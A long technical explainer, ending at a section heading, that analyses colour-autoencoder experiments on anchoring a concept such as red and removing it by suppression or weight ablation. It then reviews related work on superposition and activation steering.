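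A rough calculation shows how far the repulsion has to fade. *Experiment 2.10.1* is a variant with no anti-anchor, so only two penalties compete over the first dimension. At step 750 the anchor has a weight of 0.12 and the anti-subspace penalty a weight of 0.005. Pure red gets a label 8% of the time, so the anchor's average weight for it is 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.0096. Leaving out the other terms, and assuming that the program averages each penalty over the whole batch, pure red has an average loss of

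0.0096 × (1 − ẑ₁) + 0.005 × ẑ₁²,

where ẑ₁ is the first number in its representation. This is lowest at ẑ₁ = 0.0096 / (2 × 0.005) = 0.96, close to the anchor. At the anti-subspace penalty's starting weight of 0.25, the lowest point would be at ẑ₁ = 0.02, and red would hardly enter its own dimension. A penalty that applies to every sample easily overwhelms one that applies to a few, unless its weight is far smaller.

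In the anchored architecture, the subspace penalty stays high for most of training so that the bright colours form a wheel. The anchor weight peaks in the middle of training to turn the wheel until red points in the chosen direction. The separation weight starts low and fades during the second half.

In both cases all the penalties reach zero at step 1,425, and the network trains on reconstruction alone for the last 75 steps. Red stays close to the anchor even though no penalty holds it there. The average anchor penalty on the validation colours was 0.0029 over the 60 anchored networks and 0.0012 over the 60 isolated ones. These penalties correspond to angles of about 4° and 3° from the anchor. The worst isolated network had a penalty of 0.03, or about 14°. Average reconstruction error was no more than about 0.0001 in either group, so the networks still reconstructed colours almost perfectly.

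The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, also follows a schedule. It rises to 0.01 in the first 10 steps and to 0.1 by about step 750, then falls to 0.05 at the end. Fraser and Wielopolski specify all these schedules like keyframes in animation, giving values at a few steps while the program fills in the rest. The three concept penalties in the isolated architecture required ten such values in total.

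The researchers set only ten values, but they did so by eye. They already knew what a good arrangement of colours looked like, so the result depended on that knowledge as well as on the labels. They did not find fixed weights that worked, which is evidence that a schedule makes the search easier, but not that good fixed weights don't exist.

Some readers of the project worried that any training pressure on representations would teach a network to hide its concepts. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that the method never penalises a network for representing a concept, and only indicates where to put it. This is a good answer for the anchored architecture but a less complete one for the isolated architecture, where the early repulsion penalises red for being in the first dimension. The other four dimensions can hold the whole colour cube, so the network can learn red there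 first and move it later. In the autoencoder, the representation vector has a fixed length, so any colour that reaches the anchor leaves no copy in the other dimensions. A network with other places to store information could keep the earlier copy.

### What went wrong on the way

Fraser initially expected a network to learn a tidier arrangement if it trained on the simplest colours first. *Experiment 1.3* began with bright hues and introduced darker colours later. *Experiment 1.5* added an anchor that held the primary and secondary colours in place once the first phase had arranged them.

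In the version that started with just those six colours, about a quarter of the runs ended up "crumpled", with colours out of order and no complete colour wheel. The good and bad runs differed only in their random starting weights. New colours also distorted the arrangement unless Fraser introduced them gently, with a low weight or a low learning rate.

Animated plots showed that the crumpling happened in the first phase, when the network had to fit just six colours with a hidden layer of 16 units. It could do so in many ways that left no sensible place for the colours added later. The six were also a poor sample of the colour cube, because they were its corners without black and white.

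*Experiment 1.7* dropped the stages. The network saw every colour from the start, and the penalties applied to individual samples according to their labels. The crumpling disappeared, and the colours settled into a smooth sphere on every run. Fraser explains this by citing research on critical learning periods, which found that networks become harder to reshape after early training. This explanation fits the animations, but the experiment changed how the penalties applied as well as the order of the colours, so the order may not be the whole cause. Either way, the practical advice is to start with the full range of data.

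Fraser also thought that abrupt changes in the weights might be disrupting training, and compared a smooth schedule with a stepped one designed to match it. The stepped version had brief jumps in the loss, but the two networks finished with almost the same arrangement. At one intermediate stage, the smooth version was more irregular, with a rough patch near pink. The project kept smooth schedules because they are easier to write down.

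The early networks used a penalty to push representations towards the sphere, rather than dividing each representation by its length. The penalty was based on the squared difference between the length and 1. All the colours started close together near the centre, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty was to move the whole cluster to one small patch of the sphere. To spread the colours out, Fraser added a repulsion between points that grew roughly as 1/d², where d is the straight-line distance between two points.

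The two penalties worked against each other. Pushing two points apart in a straight line usually moves them off the sphere, and the length penalty then pulls them back. The repulsion term, 1/d², also has no upper limit and reaches 10,000 at a distance of 0.01. With only six colours in training, the combined loss climbed from around 1 to nearly 10,000, and by then the reconstruction error was a negligible part of it.

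Fraser solved this by basing the repulsion on angle, raising the cosine similarity to a power (10 at first, later 100). This repulsion moves points along the surface without changing their length, so the two penalties no longer conflict. It is also at most 1 for each pair, however close the points get. Fraser could then leave it on throughout training.

The rest of the loss also came to depend more on angle. *Experiment 2.4* applied the separation, plane and anchor penalties after the division by length, because all three depend mainly on angle. The anchor penalty used straight-line distance until *Experiment 2.8* replaced it with an angle, which made little noticeable difference. By the final experiments, the length penalty was gone and the division alone kept the length at 1.

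Experiment 2.8 was also the first attempt to keep cyan out of red's dimension. It represented each colour with four numbers, which left too little room to isolate red. It used an anti-anchor opposite red but no anti-subspace penalty. The anti-anchor penalty never settled, but the other loss curves looked acceptable, and the network reproduced every colour with an error below 0.0005. Red was on its anchor, and the opposite side was nearly empty.

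The plots showed that the anti-anchor had pushed many pinks, greys and greens into red's half of the sphere. As a result, deleting the dimension spoiled far more than red. Reconstruction error did not reveal this, because a network can reproduce colours perfectly from an arrangement that is useless for the planned intervention.

*Experiment 2.9* added a fifth number, an extra hidden layer in each half of the network, and labels for dull colours to keep them out of the first two dimensions. This time most colours formed a thin, flat base, with the reds rising from it towards the anchor. The notebook's explanation for the earlier failure is that there were too many constraints for such a small network. That is plausible, but Experiment 2.9 made three changes at once and trained only one network, so its results don't show which change mattered. The published version, Experiment 2.9.1, replaced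 the labels for dull colours with the anti-subspace penalty on all samples and repeated the training from 60 random starts.

### How little is new at test time

The training grid covers the whole colour cube, including its corners, and the validation colours lie at the centres of the grid's cells. Each validation colour is surrounded by eight training colours, which differ from it by 1/14 (about 0.07) in each of red, green and blue. A low error on the validation colours shows that the network can fill small gaps between colours it was trained on many times. It doesn't show how the network would handle a region of colours left out of training, because the grid leaves no region out.

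The labels are a partial exception. In a typical run, over 90% of the colours never get a red label, although the network trains on all of them. Many of these unlabelled colours, such as dark reds and pale pinks, still have to end up at a suitable distance from the anchor. They do so because the encoder gives similar inputs similar representations and the reconstruction loss keeps those representations in a usable order.

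For a language model, the harder case is a form of the concept that is absent or nearly absent from the training data, such as a kind of flattery that appears in no labelled passages and hardly any unlabelled ones. The colour task could easily imitate this. One could leave every dark red out of training, label only bright reds, and then check whether the trained network places dark reds near the anchor.

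## Removing red and measuring the damage

Once training has put red in the first number of the representation, an experimenter can remove it by suppression or by weight ablation. Both set that number to zero, but at different points in the calculation, and the code for suppression has a condition that ablation lacks. These two details explain most of the differences in the results.

### One vector through each intervention

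The anchored network's encoder produces four numbers, z, and the network divides them by their length to get ẑ. Suppression acts after this division. With the anchor at v = (1, 0, 0, 0), it computes

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v) v,

which subtracts the part of ẑ that lies along the anchor. The decoder receives the result without another division, so its length is usually below 1.

Weight ablation acts before the division. The experimenter sets three groups of weights to zero:

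W_enc[1, all] = 0, b_enc[1] = 0, W_dec[all, 1] = 0.

Removing red means zeroing the encoder weights and bias that produce the first number, and the decoder weights that multiply it. The first number is then always 0, and the network divides the remaining three by their own length to bring them back to length 1. Zeroing only the decoder weights would leave out this rescaling, because the encoder would still include the first number when computing the length.

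The table follows three made-up vectors through both interventions.

| Encoder output z | After the division, ẑ | After suppression | After weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0, 0), an orange | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| (−4, 3, 0, 0), a colour on cyan's side | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| (5, 0.03, −0.04, 0), almost pure red | (1, 0.006, −0.008, 0) | (0, 0.006, −0.008, 0) | (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0) |

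Suppression does not change the colour on cyan's side, although the formula above would turn it into (0, 0.6, 0, 0). In *Experiment 2.1*, the notebook that defines the interventions, the code raises any negative alignment with the anchor to 0 before using it to calculate the suppression strength. In *Experiment 2.4.1*, which produced the main results for the anchored network, the strength is 1 for any positive alignment and 0 otherwise. Suppression therefore acts only on red's half of the sphere. Ablation changes the weights, which process every colour, so it removes both ends of the axis. It also sends the orange and the colour on cyan's side to the same point, where the decoder cannot tell them apart.

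An appendix to Fraser and Wielopolski's paper describes the main intervention slightly differently, with a strength that rises in proportion to the alignment. That version would remove only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from the orange's redness of 0.8, leaving 0.16. The notebook's full-strength version matches the main formula and the square law that the paper derives from it.

Suppression leaves the almost pure red very close to the centre of the sphere, where no colour was during training. Ablation stretches the tiny remainder, 0.03 and −0.04, to full length. Those two numbers had almost no effect on the network before, so training would have done little to constrain them, but after ablation they determine the output colour.

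### What error to expect

Fraser and Wielopolski measured damage as the average of the squared errors in red, green and blue. Both their predictions for pure red, (1, 0, 0), depend on what the decoder outputs after redness is removed.

After suppression, the decoder receives almost nothing and has to rely on its biases, the constants it adds whatever the input. If these produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the error is

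[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 1/4.

After ablation, the decoder receives a full-length vector in some other direction. If the resulting colour is random, with each of r, g and b equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average value of (1 − r)² is 1/3, and so are the averages of g² and b². The expected error is

(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/3.

The error can be higher than either number. It would be 2/3 if red came out as white and 1 if it came out as cyan.

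### Which colours suffered

The table gives the increase in error for the networks that Fraser and Wielopolski chose for their main results, from *Experiment 2.4.1* and *Experiment 2.9.1*. The isolated network has a dimension reserved for red. Repulsion, in the third column, is another kind of steering that rotates every representation on red's side until it is 89° from the anchor, keeping its length at 1. It does not change those on the other side.

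| Colour (RGB) | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: repulsion | Anchored: ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Orange (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Pink (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Magenta (1, 0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
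| Lime (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Green (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Teal (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cyan (0, 1, 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Black, greys, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the anchored network, suppression raised red's error by 0.28 and left cyan's unchanged. Ablation damaged cyan as much as red, and teal as much as orange. Fraser had predicted this in *Experiment 2.6*, the first attempt at deletion, reasoning that the dimension held a whole scale from warm to cool, with red and cyan at its ends. Ablation also raised cyan's error by 0.25 in networks without the penalty that arranges the bright colours in a wheel.

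Ablation differs from suppression in that it acts on both sides and restores the length to 1. Repulsion also restores the length but acts on only one side. In the repulsion column, the warm colours are damaged almost exactly as much as under ablation, but cyan is not, so the damage to cyan comes from ablation acting on both sides.

Reserving the dimension solved this problem. The isolated network had almost nothing at cyan's end of the axis, so ablation raised red's error by 0.34 without affecting cyan's accuracy. Fraser and Wielopolski also removed the dimension from the network altogether, and the errors were identical.

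Removing red also damages colours close to it. Orange and pink lost about 0.14 and 0.12, but they appear only in the notebook's longer list. The paper's main table covers red and six colours that aren't close to it (lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white), so a reader could easily conclude that only red suffers. Fraser and Wielopolski regard the losses in nearby colours as correct behaviour, since orange contains a lot of red, and their scoring rewards them. Someone who wanted to delete red and keep orange would consider the damage to orange a side-effect.

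Suppression, unlike ablation, lets the experimenter adjust how far the damage spreads. *Experiment 2.1* includes versions that start only above a chosen alignment and strengthen gradually. If suppression starts at an alignment of 0.5 and rises in a straight line to full strength at 1, the orange with alignment 0.8 has a strength of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. It therefore loses 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of its redness and keeps 0.32. The drawback is that more red gets through in the colours next to red.

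The error also doesn't show what a damaged colour turns into. In *Experiment 2.2*, the first test of suppression, pure red came out middle grey, as expected, but red-orange came out green rather than a fainter red-orange. Geometrically, red-orange is mostly red with a slight lean towards yellow and green, so removing the red part leaves only that lean.

### How well the predictions did

Red's error after suppression was 0.284. The paper's abstract says the errors approach "theoretical bounds", but red's error exceeds the supposed bound of 0.25, so 0.25 is better described as the error to expect if the decoder falls back on middle grey.

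The measured errors suggest that the decoder often produces something other than mid-grey. A slightly lighter grey, with 0.58 in each channel, would give the anchored network's error of 0.284. The isolated network's error of 0.213 cannot come from any grey, since the grey closest to red, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), has an error of 0.222. Any colour closer to red than this has more red than the average of its green and blue, so even full-strength suppression left pure red slightly reddish in the isolated network. According to the notebook, this network was not designed for suppression, but the same could happen in any network, because nothing in training controls what the decoder produces at the centre of the sphere.

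Red's error after ablation most likely matches 1/3 because the network turned red into one particular colour at a corner of the RGB cube, which happens to have the same error as the average over random colours. In the anchored network, ablation raised red's error by 0.332687, from 0.000646 to 0.333333. A random colour would hardly ever match 1/3 to six decimal places, but black, yellow and magenta each differ from red by exactly 1 in a single channel, so each gives an error of exactly 1/3. The network can easily produce a corner colour because the model code in *Experiment 2.3* clips outputs to between 0 and 1 during testing. In *Experiment 2.6*, ablated red came out nearly black.

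The 1/3 figure also rests on a doubtful assumption, that the colours replacing red are a random sample of the cube. Ablated red has to land at a right angle to the anchor, where the anchored network places colours that include black, the greys, white, lime and purple. Outputting mid-grey instead of red would give an error of 0.25, black 0.33, lime or purple 0.42 and white 0.67. An error near 1/3 therefore shows that the network no longer reproduces red, but it is weak evidence about why.

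### Deleting every hue

*Experiment 2.7.1* tested whether ablation works on a circular concept such as hue. Its networks represented each colour as four numbers and had no anchor for red. A penalty confined the bright colours to the first two dimensions, and Fraser then ablated both.

Errors rose for every vivid colour, and by no more than 0.001 for black, white and the greys. The increase was 0.33 for red and blue, about 0.31 to 0.32 for green, yellow and cyan, and 0.25 for magenta. For the colours between these, such as orange and azure, it was between 0.16 and 0.19.

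Orange was damaged only half as much as red because the colours collapsed towards greys of different brightness. Red, green and blue turned dark, while yellow, cyan and magenta turned light. Red's total error was again 1/3 to six decimal places, which is consistent with red turning black. Changing yellow to white would also give an error of 1/3. Orange lies midway in brightness, and changing (1, 0.5, 0) to middle grey gives an error of (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.17, close to the measured 0.16.

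The network therefore lost information about hue but kept some about brightness. In one respect the result is cleaner than the deletion of red, because removing hue naturally leaves the greys. It needed no repulsive penalties, since the aim was to remove every colour in the plane.

However, the scores were lower than for red. Fraser compared the damage with each colour's vibrancy (saturation times value) raised to the power 2.3. The best of 60 networks scored 0.91, the average was 0.82 and the worst was 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the shortfall comes from the measure, which predicts equal damage to red and orange because both have a vibrancy of 1. A network that turns orange into middle grey and red into black can't match this prediction perfectly.

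### Why the error should follow the square of similarity

For suppression, Fraser and Wielopolski predicted the whole pattern of damage as well as the error for red. Suppression moves a representation by exactly its alignment with the anchor, ẑ · v, so a colour with an alignment of 0.5 moves half as far as pure red. If the decoder is roughly linear, meaning that its output changes in proportion to its input, that colour's output changes by half as much too. The error is a squared distance, which makes it a quarter of red's, or about 0.07 in the anchored network. In general,

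error ∝ (ẑ · v)².

The argument needs one more link, because the researchers did not plot error against alignment. They plotted it against the similarity formula built from hue, saturation and value, and assumed that

ẑ · v ≈ similarity to red.

They call this the "key empirical assumption" and attribute it to training. Nothing in the loss requires it. The anchor penalty pulls labelled reds toward one point, and the positions of the other colours depend on how the network arranges them around it.

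Orange and yellow show how much this matters. By the formula, their similarities to red are 0.67 and 0.33. If the hues were instead evenly spaced around a wheel, orange would be 30° from red, with a cosine of 0.87, and yellow would be 60° from red, with a cosine of 0.5. Squaring each similarity or cosine and multiplying the result by red's error of 0.284 gives two sets of predictions.

| Colour | Predicted from the similarity formula | Predicted from an even wheel | Measured |
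|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.126 | 0.213 | 0.154 |
| Yellow | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.046 |

The measured damage falls between the two. The network may have spaced its hues unevenly, or the decoder may not be linear over such large changes. The experimenters can't tell these explanations apart from the errors alone, but they could by measuring each colour's alignment and plotting the error against it.

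The hand-built similarity formula also has some odd results. It gives hue less weight in dull colours by treating their hues as partly alike. Vivid cyan has a similarity to red of 0, but the paler cyan (0.5, 1, 1) has a similarity of 0.125. Squaring reduces this to 0.016, so the oddity has little effect on the scores, but it makes the formula a questionable standard for judging small side-effects.

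The damage from ablation fitted the cube of similarity. Fraser and Wielopolski had not predicted this, but they suggest that it arises because ablation acts before the network divides each representation by its length. The geometry gives this idea some support. If a representation has alignment s with the anchor, ablating it and then stretching it back to unit length moves it by a squared distance of 2 − 2√(1 − s²). For pure red this is 2, so the squared distance as a fraction of red's is 1 − √(1 − s²).

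| Alignment s | s² | s³ | 1 − √(1 − s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The last column is closer to the cube than to the square throughout, which makes the conjecture plausible. But the calculation does not produce a cube law, and its curve differs visibly from a cube near red. It also assumes that the decoder stays linear while red moves through 90°, which is hard to believe.

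### How much the scores show

The selectivity score is R² for a straight-line fit of error against the chosen power of similarity, the share of the variation in error that the line accounts for. A score of 1 means every colour falls exactly on the line. The anchored network scored 0.99 for suppression but 0.37 for ablation, because the damage to cyan's side made the fit poor. The isolated network scored 0.98 for both.

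R² measures the pattern of the damage, not its size. The score would be the same if an intervention did a tenth of the damage to every colour, leaving red almost intact. It would also be the same if the damage to every colour, including the greys, rose by 0.1. The errors by colour rule out both possibilities for the chosen networks, so the score is best read alongside them.

The score is also poor at distinguishing one power from another. If the similarities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the damage followed the cube exactly, a plot against the square would still score 35/36, or 0.97. The real similarities are not evenly spread, but the results show a sign of the same problem. Repulsion stretches representations much as ablation does, and it scored 0.98 against the square. The high scores are good evidence that damage rises smoothly with similarity to red, but much weaker evidence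 for a square or cube law. The experimenters also chose the cube after looking at the results, which tends to raise a score.

The headline figures of 0.99 and 0.98 come from the best of 60 training runs. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski discarded every network that another one matched or beat on all the measures they considered, such as reconstruction error and selectivity. This left 4 anchored networks and 22 isolated ones. They chose the most selective network from each group, which in both cases was also the most selective of all 60. They report the averages too.

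| | Best run | Average and standard deviation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchored network | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Ablation, isolated network | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 |

Choosing the best run hardly matters for suppression, because even the worst network scored 0.88 and someone who trained a single network could expect a similar result. It matters a great deal for ablation, where the worst isolated network scored 0.06, far below the 0.37 of the anchored network with no reserved dimension. The best run is reasonable evidence that a clean deletion is possible, but its score is a poor estimate of what a single run would achieve.

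Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the wider spread to the stretching after ablation. The comparison alone does not establish this, because the isolated networks also had a fifth number, extra layers and repulsive penalties, any of which could make training less consistent.

### What can be known in advance

In the 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, Fraser states that one can use the geometry to bound the side effects of removing an anchored concept before removing it. Fraser contrasts this with gradient routing, which also places concepts during training but whose side effects researchers have to measure.

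Suppression moves each representation by exactly its alignment with the anchor, so a colour at a right angle to red does not move. An experimenter can predict how far suppression will move a colour by running it through the encoder and reading the first number. Ablation also has a formula for the distance, and for colours with a small alignment the distance is nearly the same. These formulas hold for any known direction, including one that a researcher finds by searching a trained network, so the limit on movement does not depend on anchoring. If anchoring works, it makes that limit useful by ensuring that related concepts lie close to the direction and unrelated ones lie at right angles to it.

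The experimenter has to check whether training has done this. Plots of the representations can reveal a misplaced colour before the deletion, but only after training has finished and only for the colours plotted. Predicting the damage to an untested input requires the link between similarity and alignment, which is an observation about these networks.

The proposal describes the score of 0.99 as showing that suppression follows cos²θ, where θ is the angle between a representation and the anchor. The score actually compares error with the similarity formula, so it tests the geometry and the link between angle and suppression together. This makes the result more impressive in one way, because the formula uses only the input colour, but the result also depends on the colour domain, where a reasonable similarity formula was available.

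The geometry limits how far a representation moves, but the change in the output colour also depends on how sensitive the decoder is to that movement. One could calculate a maximum sensitivity from the decoder's weights and use it to turn the distance into a guaranteed limit on the error. Fraser and Wielopolski instead assumed a roughly linear decoder, which gives an expected pattern but no guarantee.

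Geometry is least useful for predicting what happens to red, the colour being removed. It determines how far red must move when ablated, but red's new colour depends on what remains of its representation, which training did not control.

### Giving red somewhere to go

Fraser and Wielopolski suggested that both interventions would benefit from a chosen fallback, so that the network would not rely on the decoder's biases or on whatever remained after ablation. They pointed to optimal ablation, a 2024 method by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson that replaces a removed component with a constant chosen for the purpose.

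In July 2026, Fraser rebuilt the five-number experiment while preparing for the work on transformers, and ran extra tests on the variation between runs. In an update on Manifund, Fraser reported that defining a target for the deleted concept solved the problem. The update gives no scores, so it is unclear how narrow the spread became and whether the best runs improved along with the worst.

A made-up example shows why a target could help. Suppose ablation leaves almost pure red with (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0) in one network and (0, −0.04, 0.03, 0) in another. Dividing each vector by its length gives (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0) and (0, −0.8, 0.6, 0), which point in nearly opposite directions and could decode to very different colours. If the experimenter adds a fixed vector, (0, 0, 0, 0.5), before the division, both reds end up within 6° of (0, 0, 0, 1). The same addition turns the orange from the start of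 the section by only about 9°, because its remainder, (0, 3, 0, 0), is much larger.

This result supports Fraser and Wielopolski's explanation for the spread, because the target specifically replaces the uncontrolled remainder. It also gives a stronger reason to expect the predicted error. If the experimenter makes middle grey the target and the decoder reproduces it correctly, red's error will be 1/4 by design.

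## Adding what colour lacks: many concepts in few dimensions

The colour autoencoder has enough dimensions for everything it must represent, so it does not need superposition, in which a network with more concepts than dimensions lets their directions overlap. Colours also overlap, but they do so because they are related, as orange is to the red it contains. Under superposition, suppressing one concept can damage an unrelated one.

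### What an overlap of 0.3 costs

Suppose a network represents rain by v = (1, 0) and taxes by w = (0.3, 0.954). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. The network represents a text about taxes alone as w, so a later layer that projects this vector onto v to measure rain gets 0.3 even though the text never mentions rain, an error called interference.

Suppressing rain turns the text about taxes into (0, 0.954). A layer that measures taxes by taking the dot product with w now gets 0.954² = 0.91 instead of 1. In general, a concept whose direction has cosine similarity s with the suppressed one loses a fraction s² of its reading, which is 9% here.

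A text about both topics has the representation v + w = (1.3, 0.954), and each concept reads as 1.3. After suppression, the reading for taxes is again 0.91. Of the 0.39 it lost, 0.3 was interference from rain. Suppression leaves the same vector however strongly the text was about rain, so it removes rain completely, but it also removes part of the signal for taxes.

### Room in high dimensions

Two concepts can be at right angles in two dimensions, but a third must overlap with at least one of them. With more dimensions, even random directions are close to right angles. The squares of a unit vector's D entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/D in a random unit vector w. If v lies along the first axis, its cosine similarity with w is w's first entry, which has a typical size of 1/√D. That is 0.5 in 4 dimensions and 0.125 in 64, the width of Fraser's colour-mixing transformer. The average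 effect of suppression on an unrelated concept is the square of this, or 25% in 4 dimensions and 1.6% in 64.

Adding concepts does not change the average, but it makes each concept more likely to have a close neighbour. The first three rows below are estimates for random directions. The last comes from SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who adjusted the directions slightly to reduce their overlap.

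| Dimensions | Concepts | Typical cosine similarity, ignoring sign | Closest neighbour | Loss if that neighbour goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 64 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 64 | 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.48 | 23% |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.036 | 0.15 | 2% |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, would overlap about as much as those in the last row. Removing several concepts weakens the others more than removing one. Suppressing ten random directions in 64 dimensions removes an average of 10/64, or 16%, of every unrelated concept.

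*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a mathematical result that suggests large networks have room for very many concepts: the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The growth rate depends on how much overlap one accepts. Among random directions in D dimensions, pairs with a cosine similarity above ε start to appear once there are roughly e^(ε²D/4) directions. For ε = 0.1, this is about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, but only about one in 64 dimensions. Careful placement does better than chance, since 64 dimensions always have room for 64 mutually perpendicular directions. Still, a toy network that represents many concepts in few dimensions may have much more interference than a language model.

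Trained networks do not place their concepts at random, however, and the arrangement they choose can matter more than the average overlap.

### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network. They built the simplest network they could in which it might appear. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

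h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned to that feature.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version of the network without the ReLU kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. The full network did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first by putting pairs in opposite directions.

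An example with two features in one dimension shows why. Let W = (1, −1). The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and outputs of 0.8 and −0.8 before the ReLU, which sets the second to 0, so the final output matches the input. The input (0.8, 0.3) gives h = 0.5 and a final output of (0.5, 0), which is wrong for both features. Sharing a dimension therefore works well as long as the two features seldom occur together.

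If the features are equally important and each is present 10% of the time, sharing gives an average squared error of 0.0033, while dropping one feature and always guessing its average gives 0.031. If both are always present, the error is 0.33 for sharing and 0.083 for dropping. The two errors are equal when each feature is present 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison, varying importance as well as rarity, and trained ten networks at each setting. In both the calculation and the trained networks, the arrangement changed abruptly.

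When 90% of feature values were zero, five features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features are 72° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.31, almost the same as for rain and taxes. Suppressing one feature would remove about 10% of each neighbour. The other two features have a cosine similarity of −0.81 with the suppressed one. Fraser's version of suppression acts only on positive alignments, so it would leave these two unchanged when they occur alone, but deleting the whole axis would remove 65% of each.

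In the colour network, deleting red's axis destroyed cyan because cyan is red's opposite in hue. The 2022 model, by contrast, puts unrelated features opposite each other, so a developer who deleted a dimension from such a network could lose a concept that nobody would have thought to test.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to their model, and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. The model has remained useful as a testbed. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used a version with 1,000 features. It recommends using weight decay, a standard adjustment to the size of a network's weights during training, to control how much superposition occurs, which lets an experimenter vary superposition without changing the data.

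### Steering when the space fills up

*Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) tested how well steering works on harder tasks. Its toy network does multi-label classification, giving each input several labels at once. A hypothetical network might report an object's shape, size and material, and steering it could mean changing its activations so that it reports "wood" whatever the object's material.

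The comparison covered several steering adapters, which are small add-ons that alter the activations. The simplest is a steering vector, which makes the same change to every representation. The more expressive adapters use projections, so the change depends on the original representation.

Krasheninnikov and Krueger varied the difficulty in three ways: the number of features per dimension, the number of attributes they steered, and the number of values the steered attribute could take. Steering vectors did worse as the task became more complex. The expressive adapters lost performance only when they had too little data. With little data, steering vectors usually did better than the adapters at every level of complexity.

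The effect of the number of values is the easiest of these to work out by hand. Suppose there are K materials, each with its own direction at a right angle to the others. A common steering vector for wood is the wood direction minus the average of the other materials' directions. Adding this to a glass object gives wood a score of 1 and leaves glass with 1 − 1/(K − 1). With 3 materials glass scores 0.5, but with 11 it scores 0.9, almost as high as wood. A stronger vector would widen the gap, but it would also shift any attribute whose direction overlaps with it more. Using a projection to remove whatever material is there and then adding wood works equally well from any starting material.

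Steering vectors probably do better with little data because they have fewer numbers to learn. In 64 dimensions, a steering vector has 64, while an adapter that multiplies the representation by a full matrix has 4,096.

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* describes experiments with the same kind of toy task, including a clear case in which no fixed vector is sufficient. It proposes adding a vector that depends linearly on the current activations. This method did better than a fixed vector when the activation space was constrained, but needed more data on easy tasks. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations, helped both methods considerably.

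These results are mildly encouraging for anchoring. Suppression subtracts a different amount from each representation, so it resembles the projections more than the steering vectors. If the anchor has worked, the direction is already known and doesn't need to be learned from data. This applies only to removing a concept, not to replacing one value with another.

Krasheninnikov and Krueger list the absence of superposition among their limitations, although they varied how tightly they packed the features. Tight packing differs from superposition. In the 2022 model, features can share a dimension because most are absent from any one input, whereas an object in *Steering Clear* always has a material, a shape and a size. *Steering Clear* also has no continuous features, such as redness, and no experiments on language models.

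Later work on language models also suggests that steering gets harder as the number of attributes grows. In *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025), the refusal rates of three methods fell from 0.985–1.000 when they steered only for safety to 0.955–0.980 when they steered for several attributes together, and grammar errors rose. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports strong gains for most attributes when steering two to four at once, but more attributes decline at nine or ten. It explains this as interference, in which strong attributes such as refusal overpower weaker ones.

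*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which Krasheninnikov and Krueger also worked on, tested steering vectors directly with seven types of prompt. All seven produced the desired effect on average, but results varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended. The paper suggests that steering vectors are unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. This problem is different from crowding, and a toy task with a clear direction for every label would not reveal it.

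### Correlated concepts and wrong directions

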